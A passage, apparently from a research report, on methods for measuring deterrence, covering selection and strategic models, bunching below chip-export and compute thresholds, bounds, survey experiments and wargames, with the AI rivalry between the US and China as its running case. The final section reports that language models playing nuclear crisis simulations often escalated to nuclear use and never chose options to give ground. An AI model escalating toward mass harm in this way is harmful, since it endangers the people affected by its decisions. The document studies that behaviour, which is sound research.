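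Many officials regard such activity as a failure of deterrence. *The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) argues that it could also be a success, because a challenger may limit its aggression in response to a credible threat of escalation, and develops a formal model of this choice. *Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022), an earlier article by most of the same scholars, describes the participants as "pulling-their-punches". A challenger holding back in this way could do more, and would if the threat were weaker.

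Russia's conduct towards three neighbours fits the argument, because it used more force against the two that no alliance had promised to defend. Estonia, a NATO member since 2004, suffered weeks of cyberattacks in 2007, which Estonian officials blamed on Russia and which killed nobody. Georgia and Ukraine did not belong to NATO. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 in a five-day war that killed about 850 people. It sent soldiers without insignia to seize Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full invasion of the country in 2022.

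But a small move can also mean that the challenger cares little about the issue. Russian leaders have shown far more interest in Ukraine than in Estonia, and that alone could produce the same pattern. A challenger may also lack the strength for anything larger. In an article on the Russian build-up around Ukraine, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues themselves described Russia's choice of a shadow war as a sign of relative weakness. A weaker state may still be deterred, since it has reason to avoid a larger fight it expects to lose, but a state that is simply unable to fight a larger war is held back by a lack of means.

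Counting large and small moves separately helps tell these explanations apart, especially if only some targets gain protection. Suppose a challenger makes six large and four small moves a year against each of two groups of countries. An alliance then promises to defend one group. The table gives invented numbers for the following year.

| Explanation | Moves against protected countries | Moves against unprotected countries |
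|---|---|---|
| The alliance displaced large moves | 1 large, 9 small | 6 large, 4 small |
| The challenger lost interest in the protected group | 1 large, 1 small | 6 large, 4 small |
| Small moves became cheaper or more effective | 1 large, 9 small | 1 large, 9 small |

An analyst who counted only large moves against protected countries would see the same drop from six to one in every row. By also counting small moves, the analyst can tell displacement from lost interest, and by checking the unprotected group, can tell displacement from better tools. Real data would be much harder to interpret, because small moves are easier to hide and observers may look more closely for them once an alliance exists. A recorded rise from four to nine could then reflect only better detection.

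The defender may be deterred as well. Maass (2025) argues that grey-zone aggressors avoid international law's relatively clear limits on armed force, and discourage an armed reply by raising the prospect of escalation. A long run of small moves can therefore mean that each side is restraining the other. Whether this outcome is a success depends on how much harm the small moves do, which counting them does not measure. For instance, nine thefts of model weights could harm an AI company more than damage to one data centre.

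### Bunching just below a threshold

When crossing a known line triggers a response, actors who want to avoid the response have reason to stop just before the line. An excess of cases just short of the line is called bunching, and the corresponding shortfall just past it is called missing mass. Economists developed methods to measure both from tax records, in which many people report incomes just below the point where a higher rate starts.

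The analyst sorts the cases into narrow bins by size and sets aside the bins near the threshold. The analyst then fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the remaining bins and extends it across the gap. The curve estimates how many cases each bin would contain without the threshold. Suppose a rule restricts chips with a performance score of 2,400 or more, and the counts of chip designs are as follows.

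| Performance score | Designs expected from the curve | Designs observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200–2,399 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| 2,400–2,599 | 9 | 1 | −8 |
| 2,600–2,799 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| 2,800–2,999 | 7 | 5 | −2 |

The curve predicts 24 designs between 2,400 and 2,999, but there are only ten, so 14 are missing. Ten extra designs appear just below the limit, which suggests that companies scaled down ten of the 14. They may have dropped the other four or made them far more powerful. Some studies choose the range so that the number of missing cases equals the number of extra ones, which assumes that nobody abandoned a design. An analyst of deterrence should avoid that assumption, because abandoned designs leave no other trace.

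Koichiro Ito and James Sallee applied the method to manufactured goods in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018). Japan's fuel-economy targets became easier in steps as cars got heavier, so a carmaker could sometimes meet its target more cheaply by adding weight. Cars therefore bunched just above each step. Ito and Sallee estimated that makers had added an average of 110 kilograms to about 10 per cent of the vehicles on the market. When the government moved the steps, the bunching moved with them. This is good evidence that the rule caused the bunching, since engineering convenience would not have changed on the same date.

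AI chips show a similar pattern. US export rules calculate a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The limits introduced in October 2023 also depend on the chip's area. Soon afterwards, the chipmaker Nvidia introduced several products for China that fell just below those limits. In 2025 the US government began to require licences for the most important of these, the H20, and Nvidia turned to a product that met a new limit on memory speed. Reuters reported that product's specification in August 2025.

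| Nvidia product | Score or speed | Relevant limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D | about 4,700 | 4,800 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2,400 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 1,600 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 1,398 gigabytes per second | 1,400 gigabytes per second |

It is very unlikely that all four ended up there without regard to the rules. The 2025 product is especially strong evidence because its design followed the limit from processing performance to memory speed, much as Japanese cars followed the weight steps. The H20 also lost much of its value when the rules changed, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 inventory and purchase commitments in the quarter that ended in April 2025.

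Nobody appears to have published a proper estimate of missing mass for AI chips, and four products from one company don't amount to one. There are too few designs to fit a reliable curve. Counting chips sold instead of designs would give larger numbers, and sales in countries without limits could indicate what Chinese customers would otherwise have bought, but one popular design would still dominate the count.

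Officials can also set a limit to fit existing products. In January 2026 the United States agreed to consider licences for chip exports to China case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 and met a limit on memory speed. AMD's MI325X, launched in 2024, scores about 20,900. AMD can't have designed it to fit the rule, but officials may have set the limit with existing chips in mind. An analyst should therefore check that a product came after the limit before counting it as bunching.

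Thresholds for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, are even harder to study. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and extra duties for such models began in August 2025. A California law in force since January 2026 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. No proper bunching estimate appears to exist for either. The research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, so the European threshold has not kept leading developers below it, though it could still influence smaller ones.

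Finding such an effect would require accurate figures, and many companies don't publish their training compute. If outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations could appear anywhere from 0.45 to 1.8 × 10²⁵. Errors of that size would fill in a narrow gap above the threshold and flatten the pile below it. A gap above 10²⁶ could also come from technical choices unrelated to the law. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it had put more effort into improving the model after its initial training.

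Even a perfect estimate would show only that companies respond to a rule. Nvidia designs chips to fit American limits because it would otherwise need a licence from its own government, so its products are not evidence that either Beijing or Washington has deterred the other. American officials might have set a limit at 4,800 instead of 2,400 because they feared a Chinese mineral ban, but chips would bunch below 4,800 whatever the officials' reasons were.

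States sometimes face comparable lines, such as the "red lines" that governments set against other countries enriching uranium or testing a nuclear device. Altman and Miller examine these lines and ask how a country can advance its nuclear programme while limiting the punishment it provokes. A country that stops just short of such a line may well be deterred by another state. But too few countries come near one to provide a distribution for estimating how many would otherwise have crossed it.

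### Which rival explanations each design can exclude

None of the designs can rule out a hidden move, because threats also encourage secrecy. Whether they can rule out the other explanations depends on conditions that the analyst has to check in each case.

| Rival explanation | Comparing exposure | Before and after | Displacement | Bunching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No motive | Only if exposed and unexposed actors want the move equally | Yes, if the threat changed for an unrelated reason | Partly: small moves show some motive, but not a wish for larger ones | Yes, for a clear pile that follows the line when it moves |
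| No means | Only if both groups have similar means | Yes, if means stayed the same | Only if the actor could have made the larger move | Yes, if the actor makes larger versions elsewhere |
| Secret move | No | No | No | No |
| Bargain | No, if exposed actors also receive rewards | Only if no deal came at the same time | No | Only if the actor receives nothing for staying below the line |
| Cost, doubt, safety or norms | Only if these are similar in both groups | Yes, if these stayed the same | Only with a comparison group where these are similar | Yes, if none of these changes sharply at the line |

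## Modelling the whole sequence of choices

Comparing exposed actors with unexposed ones, or one period with another, usually measures general or immediate deterrence, but not both. A statistical model can cover both, with one equation for the decision to challenge and another for what follows.

### Why a regression on crises alone fails

Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, argued that researchers who have data only on crises can't avoid bias by stating, as some do, that their results hold only for crises. That caveat is enough when cases enter a sample because of something the researcher has measured. A drug trial that enrols only men, for instance, can be right about men even if the drug affects women differently. But states enter crises by choice, and some of their reasons also influence how the crisis ends. If the researcher can't measure those reasons,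 the results will be biased even for the crises in the sample.

Suppose, for example, that the part of states' motivation nobody can measure follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that only the more motivated states make a challenge. If the most motivated 73% challenge a weak threat, their average motivation is about 0.5. If only the most motivated 27% challenge a credible threat, their average is about 1.2. A researcher who runs a regression on the crises cannot observe this difference, so credible threats may seem to have provoked challengers into being unusually stubborn.

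### Selection models

The economist James Heckman developed the standard remedy, the selection model, in the 1970s. It has two equations. The first uses all the opportunities to estimate how likely each was to lead to a challenge. The second estimates the outcomes of the challenges that occurred. In Heckman's two-step version, the analyst uses the first equation to calculate the challengers' average hidden motivation (the 0.5 and 1.2 in the example) and adds it to the second as an extra variable. When the final outcome is a yes or no, such as whether the sides fought, analysts usually estimate both equations together and allow their hidden causes to be correlated, a method called bivariate probit.

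The first equation needs data on opportunities that led to no challenge, which a list of crises leaves out. The model also needs an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects whether a challenge occurs but has no separate effect on how it ends. A scheduled review of American chip rules might qualify, because it makes officials more likely to propose a new control that month but gives Beijing little reason to react differently to that control. Without such a variable, the calculated motivation nearly duplicates the other variables in the second equation, and the result depends heavily on the assumed bell curve.

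Few variables qualify in deterrence research, because a state that considers an alliance or a trade tie before making a challenge will still consider it afterwards. Even the review date would not qualify if Beijing knew it in advance and prepared a stronger response for that month.

Selection can also begin before the first decision in the model. A government that bans exports must first have chosen to acquire the legal power to do so. Signorino accepts that one can extend this reasoning back indefinitely, so that "history is one grand selection model", but replies that the size of the bias depends on how strongly the unobserved causes of the different decisions are correlated. He suggests that leaving out distant decisions may cause little bias, since people rarely look more than a few moves ahead.

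### Estimating which quiet cases were ever at risk

A selection model treats every entry on the list of opportunities as a real opportunity, but some actors may have had no motive or no means to make the move, and the analyst may not know which ones. Zero-inflated models, used for counts of moves, and split-population models, usually used for the time until a move, estimate how many such actors there are. Both assume that the cases without a move are a mixture of actors who would never have made it and actors who might have but didn't. Similarly, a batch without defects may come from a well-adjusted machine, which makes none, or from a badly adjusted one that happened to make none in that batch.

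The estimate comes from how the moves cluster within governments. Suppose that 100 governments make 30 moves in five years, with at most one move per government each year. If every government had the same 6 per cent chance each year, about 27 would have moved at least once. If only 30 were at risk, each with a 20 per cent chance each year, about 20 would have moved at least once, and more governments would have moved repeatedly. Moves concentrated in a few governments therefore suggest that many of the others were never at risk.

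With 30 moves in total, the gap between 27 and 20 is about four times the variation expected from chance. That would be strong evidence that some governments were more likely to move than others. It would not prove that the quiet governments were never at risk, because most of them would also have stayed quiet if their chance of moving were merely low. Moves may also cluster because one provokes the next, as in a round of retaliation.

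Deterrence is a more serious problem because a government that a threat has completely deterred has the same empty record as one that never wanted to act. Counts alone cannot distinguish the two, so the analyst has to decide which variables measure motive and means and which measure the threat. If the equation for who was at risk includes the threat, the model may classify deterred governments as never at risk. Like the list of opportunities, that equation should be based only on motive and means, judged as if the actor expected no response.

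### When the first actor anticipates the second

These models usually treat a challenger's decision as a weighted sum of variables, such as trade, alliances and military strength. A challenger that thinks ahead instead considers what it would get if the defender gave way and if the defender resisted, and weighs each outcome by how likely it is. Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, showed how to build this reasoning into a statistical model.

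In the simplest version the challenger decides whether to make a challenge, and the defender then decides whether to resist. If *p* is the chance that the defender resists, the formulas are:

chance of a challenge = Φ[(1 − *p*) × unresisted gain + *p* × value of a fight − value of the status quo]

chance of a fight = *p* × chance of a challenge

Φ(*z*) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. Analysts cannot observe everything the challenger cares about, so the formula uses Φ to treat the rest as noise with a standard deviation of 1. A similar formula gives *p* from the difference between what the defender gets by fighting and what it gets by giving way.

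Suppose the challenger values the status quo at 0, an unresisted gain at 1 and a fight at −1. The expression in brackets is then 1 − 2*p*. When *p* is 0.2, this equals 0.6, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73. The chance of a fight is 0.2 × 0.73, or about 0.15.

| Chance that the defender resists | Chance of a challenge | Chance of an unresisted gain | Chance of a fight | Share of challenges that end in a fight |
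|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 80% |

Challenges become steadily rarer as resistance becomes more likely. Fights become more common at first, because the defender resists a larger share of the challenges it faces, but they become rarer after *p* reaches about 0.57, because so few challengers try.

Ordinary logit and probit regressions assume that a variable changes the chance of an outcome in only one direction. A straight line fitted to the three chances of a fight gives 0.17, 0.20 and 0.24, and a logit curve would be much the same. An analyst relying on either would expect more fights when *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but there would be fewer. An analyst would conclude that credible threats cause fights if the data covered only weak defenders, and that they prevent fights if the data covered only strong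 ones. A sample of only challenges is even worse, because it shows just the last column, where the share of fights rises from 20 to 80 per cent.

A government could misjudge its own policy from the same numbers. If it raises the chance that it will resist from 0.2 to 0.5, it will have more fights than before, and critics may say the threat has failed. But it will concede without a fight in only 25 of 100 cases, instead of 58.

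Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) recall that in the 1999 simulations, logit regressions sometimes led to conclusions that were the opposite of the process that generated the data. They showed that using logit on such data has the same effect as leaving out relevant variables.

### Which omission does more harm

The usual selection model allows for correlated hidden causes but not for anticipation. Signorino's first strategic models allowed for anticipation but assumed that the hidden causes were independent. In his 2002 article, he built a model that allows for both and used artificial data to find out which omission matters more.

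Signorino simulated states' choices using the combined model. He varied the correlation between the states' hidden motives (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and the variance of the measurable payoffs, from a tenth to ten times the variance of the noise. For each of the 15 combinations, he generated 500 data sets of 2,000 observations, fitted both simpler models, and compared their predicted probabilities with the true ones.

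The strategic model had a surprisingly small bias even when the correlation it leaves out was 0.9. The selection model did worse as the measurable payoffs grew in importance, underestimating both their effect on the challenger and the correlation it is designed to capture. It was clearly better than the strategic model only when the noise had ten times the variance of the payoffs, which means the two sides knew almost nothing about each other's preferences.

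Signorino himself raised the objection that generating the data with a strategic model favoured the strategic method. He answered that most theories of international relations, and deterrence theory above all, assume that states act strategically. That justifies his choice for someone who already accepts the theory, but it can't show that real officials reason strategically. Where they don't, Signorino agrees that a traditional selection model would be better.

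### The 58 crises, modelled as a sequence

Signorino and Tarar applied the strategic approach to the 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 that Huth and Russett collected. The potential attacker attacked in 24 of them. The model covers the potential attacker's decision whether to attack and the defender's decision whether to fight for its protégé.

Defenders were more likely to fight if they had nuclear weapons, an alliance with the protégé or more trade with it. They were also more likely to fight if the balance of forces favoured their side, or if an earlier crisis with the same attacker had ended in stalemate. So were democracies, and Signorino and Tarar suggest that this may be because their leaders suffer more for backing down in public, though democracies could also be more loyal. Defenders were less likely to fight for protégés that depended on them for arms, in line with Fearon's earlier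 correlations.

Signorino and Tarar estimated the chance of war in three scenarios where the defender had no alliance with the protégé and no nuclear weapons. The estimated chance rises and then falls, much as in the worked example.

| Forces of defender and protégé relative to the attacker's | Chance that the attacker stays out | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | about 0 | 0.96 |
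| 1.25 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

A defender with half the attacker's strength almost always gives way. A defender with three quarters resists, but the attacker isn't yet deterred. Trade and arms supplies also increase from one scenario to the next, so the balance of forces doesn't account for the whole change.

The model correctly classifies 56 of the 58 decisions by attackers (over 96 per cent), compared with 34 for guessing "no attack" every time, and 54 of the 58 outcomes (93 per cent). But it has 21 coefficients for 58 crises, and Signorino and Tarar had already dropped the variables that were not statistically significant, so it should fit the data used to build it. The jump in the chance of war from 2 to 96 per cent is another reason for caution, because small samples with many variables often produce coefficients so large that nearly every outcome looks certain.

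A more demanding test is to predict cases left out of the estimation. In 1937 Soviet forces seized islands on the border of Manchukuo, a Japanese puppet state in north-east China, but withdrew after Japan matched their numbers. A year later Japan was tied down by its war in China and sent only half as many troops as the Soviet Union to another border dispute, and the two sides fought. Signorino and Tarar re-estimated the model without these two crises and correctly predicted that deterrence would succeed in the first and fail in the second. The result is encouraging, but it covers only two cases, and Signorino and Tarar had chosen the variables with those cases still in the data.

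They also used the model to estimate what would have happened in Berlin in 1948 if the United States had had no nuclear weapons. They found that the United States would almost certainly have given up the city. This agrees with Fearon's analysis, since Berlin is one of the two crises in which he thought a nuclear threat could have persuaded the challenger to stop. But the calculation changes only one variable, and without nuclear weapons the United States might have kept a much larger army in Europe.

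Signorino and Tarar describe their results as associations rather than causal effects. Arms deliveries probably don't make a defender less willing to fight, for example.

Their model also begins after the challenge and the counterthreat. Attackers appear to value war more when the protégé has an ally. Signorino and Tarar, like Fearon, suspect this is a result of selection. Modelling strategy does not remove the selection effect if the model starts at the crisis. Covering the earlier choices would add several outcomes, and they note that this would require many new observations.

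### Threats of economic sanctions

Research on economic sanctions can start a step earlier, because it has data on threats that never led to sanctions. Lacy and Niou used a formal game to show that sanctions likely to work tend to succeed as threats, so the sanctions governments impose are mostly the ones unlikely to change the target's behaviour. Miller's account of American sanctions against nuclear programmes depends on the same logic.

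Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013), in *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats*, used a statistical model that includes both sides' strategic choices to test two explanations of why sanction threats succeed. The informational explanation is that the target learns something new about the sender's determination from the threat. The coercive explanation is that the sender can exploit the target's greater dependence on the link between them. They found robust support for the coercive explanation and no evidence for the informational one.

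If the result carries over to AI competition, an analyst should pay more attention to who depends on whose chips and minerals than to how firmly each government words its threats. But dependence is usually visible before anyone makes a threat, so data on threats will miss much of its effect. Walentek and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, add commitment as a third explanation and point out that the explanations can overlap.

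### Several patterns from the same payoffs

If a threat does convey information, the model has to describe how each side's beliefs change as the dispute unfolds. *Strategic interaction and interstate crises* (2008) proposed an estimator that includes private information and learning. Models of this kind, called signalling games, often have more than one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by acting differently. The same payoffs might support one equilibrium in which threats are rare and believed, and another in which they are common and ignored. An analyst who doesn't know which equilibrium the states were in can't calculate the probability of the observed data, which standard estimation requires.

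Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2019), in *Estimating signaling games in international relations*, found that existing methods often failed to recover the true values from simulated data, however large the sample, even when the game that generated the data had only one equilibrium. They proposed three new estimators and applied them to economic sanctions. They found that leaders were most inclined to threaten sanctions when their audience costs were either low or high, a U-shaped pattern that the older methods had missed. Earlier estimates of signalling games may therefore need checking, even those from large data sets.

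Results also depend on which choices the analyst gives the players. Most models let a defender resist or give way. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev also lets the defender decide how many troops to mobilise, which changes the selection effect. He simulated disputes with low and high stakes for the defender and followed a defender with the same moderate determination through both.

- When the balance of power is 35 per cent in the defender's favour, raising the stakes lowers the chance of a challenge from 91 to 60 per cent. The challengers who remain are so determined that this defender stops trying to make them back down and prepares to fight, as Fearon's argument would suggest.
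- At 51 per cent, raising the stakes lowers the chance of a challenge from 85 to 32 per cent. But the defender can now afford to mobilise so heavily that the remaining challengers are certain to back down.

In the second situation, the threats that prevent more challenges also stop more of the challenges that still occur. An analyst therefore cannot assume a strong selection effect. This matters for technology controls because Beijing can tighten mineral exports by degrees, and a model that allows only a full ban or no response could give the wrong answer.

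### Bounds

An analyst who distrusts all these assumptions can report the range of answers consistent with the evidence. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for data with missing outcomes. Suppose the list has 40 quiet opportunities, and the evidence is good enough to classify only ten. The threat deterred the actor in seven of these, and something else explains the other three. The deterred share of all 40 then lies between 7/40 (17.5 per cent), if the threat deterred the actor in none of the remaining 30, and 37/40 (92.5 per cent), if it did so in all of them.

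The range is wide because most of the cases are unexplained, and narrowing it requires more evidence or another assumption. If budgets show that the actor lacked the means in 12 of the 30 unexplained cases, the upper bound falls to 25/40, or 62.5 per cent. An analyst might instead assume that deterrence was no more common in the unexplained cases than in the explained ones. This assumption lowers the upper bound to 70 per cent, but it is hard to defend because the most thoroughly deterred proposals leave the least evidence.

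The result also depends on how the analyst picks the cases to investigate. If the ten were a random sample of the 40, and the classifications are right, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 40 to 90 per cent. Random selection raises the lower end considerably without requiring a theory of how states behave. But it works only if the files on the chosen cases are open, and analysts usually investigate whatever has leaked.

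These figures describe quiet opportunities only. To judge how often the threat succeeded when it could make a difference, the analyst must also count the moves it failed to prevent. If there were eight, the success rate lies between 7/15 and 37/45, or about 47 and 82 per cent. This range is narrower than the first because the eight known failures appear in both calculations. If one case were misclassified and only six of the ten were deterred, the lower end would fall to 43 per cent.

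### Whether AI competition has enough cases

The worked example shows roughly how much data a model would need. Suppose a threat becomes more credible and the chance of resistance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the chance of a challenge drops from 0.50 to 0.27. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an analyst needs about 70 independent opportunities before the change and 70 after it. Detecting the smaller drop in the chance of a fight, from 0.25 to 0.22, would take about 3,000 before and 3,000 after.

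Broad American controls on chip exports to China began in October 2022, so a monthly list has only about 50 entries. With 25 months on each side of a change in the threat, the chance of detecting even the large drop in challenges would be about 40 per cent. Months are rarely independent, so the real chance is lower. The calculation also assumes a simple comparison of two rates, but a selection or strategic model has several coefficients to estimate from the same months.

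Counting each company as an observation gives a larger sample, because the Commerce Department could have listed any of hundreds of Chinese firms. Such data might show which firms Commerce prefers to list, but they would be much less useful for measuring deterrence. One truce can halt every listing at once, and hundreds of rows would then reflect a single change in the threat. Sabotage is even harder to model, because a record with few or no known incidents leaves almost nothing to estimate from.

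None of these models can yet give a credible estimate of deterrence between the United States and China over AI, but they can help in planning a study. An analyst can write down the sequence of choices, assume plausible payoffs, simulate records as short as the real one, and check how often the planned method detects the deterrent effect built into them. If it detects the effect in only four out of ten simulated records, failing to detect one in the real record is weak evidence that the threat did nothing.

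## Using experiments, wargames and forecasts to observe what history did not show

Fifty months of chip controls provide too little data to estimate a threat's effect, but researchers can create their own cases. They describe the same crisis to two groups of people, mention a threat to only one, and compare what the groups choose. If they assign people at random, the groups should differ only by chance, apart from the threat. They also record every choice, including the choice to do nothing. But the participants are not governments and suffer nothing if they choose badly.

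### Survey experiments

Fearon's audience costs, the punishments leaders face for backing down from a threat, are hard to observe in the historical record. Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2001 that leaders who would be punished severely avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so the punishments historians can find are mostly mild.

Michael Tomz avoided this problem in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by asking people about hypothetical retreats. He surveyed 1,127 American adults about a country that invades its neighbour while the United States sends no troops. In one version, the president had said from the start that the United States would stay out. In another, he had threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49 per cent disapproved of the president's conduct, compared with 33 per cent of those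 who read that he had stayed out. This 16-point difference is an audience cost and supports one premise of Fearon's theory. But the cost makes a threat more credible only if the rival expects it too. A rival who believes that a president's supporters will forgive any retreat should discount his threats, which is one reason to study political polarisation and audience costs together, as *Is there a Trump effect?* does.

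Tripwire forces are supposed to work through a similar public reaction. A tripwire is a small body of troops stationed in a country they could not defend alone. Thomas Schelling wrote that if the American garrison in West Berlin were killed, the United States would have to fight. *The Tripwire Effect* (2023), by Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, tested whether the deaths of American troops in an attack abroad made American respondents more likely to support going to war. It found weaker evidence for the theory than its popularity among strategists would suggest.

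Detecting effects this small requires large samples. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 56 per cent, a researcher needs about 1,100 people for each version of the story. Even a large effect would show only how the defender's public reacts, whereas credibility depends on what the challenger believes. The tripwire may still deter Moscow if Moscow wrongly thinks that American voters would demand revenge, but it may fail despite real public fury if Moscow expects to seize its target before help can arrive.

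To learn about challengers, researchers need people whose job involves judging threats. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) ran an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. Both public threats and costly military preparations made the politicians see a foreign leader as more determined, although how much they believed such signals varied with their general views on foreign policy.

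The usual objection to survey experiments is that ordinary respondents with nothing at stake can't stand in for leaders. In 2022, Kertzer analyzed 162 pairs of treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and the public. The two groups usually responded in much the same way, so he concluded that scholars exaggerate the gap between them. But the elites had nothing at stake either, so his finding addresses the concern about who takes part better than the concern about stakes.

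The wording of the scenario can also bias the comparison. Suppose a researcher asks American officials whether they would publish a chip rule, and tells half of them that Beijing has threatened to stop mineral exports. Those officials may infer that the rule would hurt China badly, which makes it more attractive. The experiment would then measure the combined effect of the threat and this inference. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey described this problem in 2018 and proposed remedies, such as giving both groups the same background facts, which here could include an estimate of the harm to China. A researcher can also find and correct such a flaw by running the survey again, which nobody can do with a historical crisis.

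### Wargames

In a wargame, people take roles and make decisions together over several rounds. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told The Record that she usually puts four to six players in a group and gives them cabinet posts such as head of state or finance minister. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, wargames are arguably more realistic than surveys because players' decisions have consequences within the game. Players also bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview.

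Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a game with 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises. Each group led a fictional state in a confrontation with a nuclear-armed rival. The game varied whether the group could hack the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. The study tested whether uncertainty about a vulnerability would make players strike first or hold back, and whether confidence in a cyber weapon would encourage them to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

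Schneider and colleagues found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. They saw a greater danger in overconfidence, because players who trusted their own cyber weapon planned more aggressive campaigns against the rival's forces. Vulnerable players were also more inclined to delegate or automate the decision to launch, which could lead to an accident.

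This is useful evidence about restraint, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deterrence. In every version the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the comparison can't show how players would have behaved without that risk. The scenario may also have been too general, because *Cyber operations and nuclear stability* argues that the danger depends on how a command network is built, and that highly centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

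The number of players overstates the amount of evidence, because each group makes only one decision. With four to six people in each, 580 players form between 97 and 145 groups. Suppose that in a game on AI sabotage, 40 groups of five play the American cabinet and consider attacking a Chinese AI project. Half are told that retaliation is unlikely, and 14 of these 20 groups attack. The other half are told that it is almost certain, and seven attack. The threat lowers the rate by 35 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 64. An analyst who treated the 200 players as independent would report an interval from 22 to 48, which is far too narrow.

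For the same reason, finding no effect in a small series of games is weak evidence that none exists. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. It varied what they knew about how widely a rival had adopted AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, the think tank's report on the games, found that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. Experienced officials may care more about the crisis itself, or too few groups may have played to reveal an effect.

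The recent games on advanced AI are more exploratory. RAND, an American research organisation, built one called Breakwater to study when the United States or China might attack the other's AI projects. A proposal for deterrence by sabotage relies on the possibility of such attacks. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

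RAND's shorter games put players in an American cabinet meeting during an AI crisis. In six sessions in 2025, players learned that China had an AI system that was closing off American access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the American economy, and the evidence suggested but did not prove that Beijing was responsible. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it, despite the possibility of retaliation, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. In another scenario, China announced a large AI programme. Players who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential*.

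Results from another game, Intelligence Rising, support the same conclusion. Teams play governments and AI companies, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system when they think they are falling behind.

These games do not show that retaliation fails to deter attacks on AI projects. None of them appears to have randomly assigned groups to stronger and weaker threats, so we don't know how many more players would have chosen sabotage if China had been unable to respond. The scenarios also begin with an alarming discovery, which leaves out the quiet months in which general deterrence might have worked. Girven writes that the purpose of RAND's 52 runs of nine such scenarios is preparedness, not prediction. The two-hour runs totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run, so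 splitting the players in each run into two groups with different threats would be practical.

Critics of wargames object that players take risks they would avoid in office, because nobody dies. Players may also want an interesting game and see restraint as a failure to take part. Defenders reply that for nuclear war the alternative is often no data at all. *Evidence of the unthinkable* makes this case for experimental wargames on nuclear weapons with special effects, such as a low explosive yield. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* adds that games can test paths to escalation before a real crisis occurs. Even when the overall rate of attack in a game is much too high, the difference between groups can still be accurate if low stakes make every group bolder by about the same amount. But low stakes may also make players care less about retaliation, in which case the game will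 understate deterrence.

### Crises played by language models

Human players are expensive and hard to recruit, so some researchers have replaced them with language models. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an influential early study in 2024. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional countries, choosing from actions that ranged from opening trade links to launching a nuclear attack. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2 (Discover Magazine, *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*). All of them showed some tendency to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

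In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play one another as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then acted, so they could bluff. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that players used battlefield nuclear weapons in about 75 per cent of the 21 games, while other press accounts put the figure at 95 per cent. These percentages correspond to about 16 and 20 games. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground.

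When one model made a nuclear threat, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The games start in a crisis, so this apparent evidence against deterrence covers only immediate deterrence. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that the leaders in the scenarios often faced a first strike or annihilation, and that Payne did not use the companies' best models. His paper had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science described it.

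The instructions can change the result completely. GPT-5.2 was passive in Payne's open-ended games but became ruthless when it faced a deadline. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. The models took opportunities to calm the crisis until the researchers gave them an explicit goal. League and Dawson ran only a few games, but their result makes it hard to describe a model as simply aggressive or cautious. If an experimenter tells a model to "win the dispute", the experimenter has supplied much of the motive that a deterrence study is trying to investigate.

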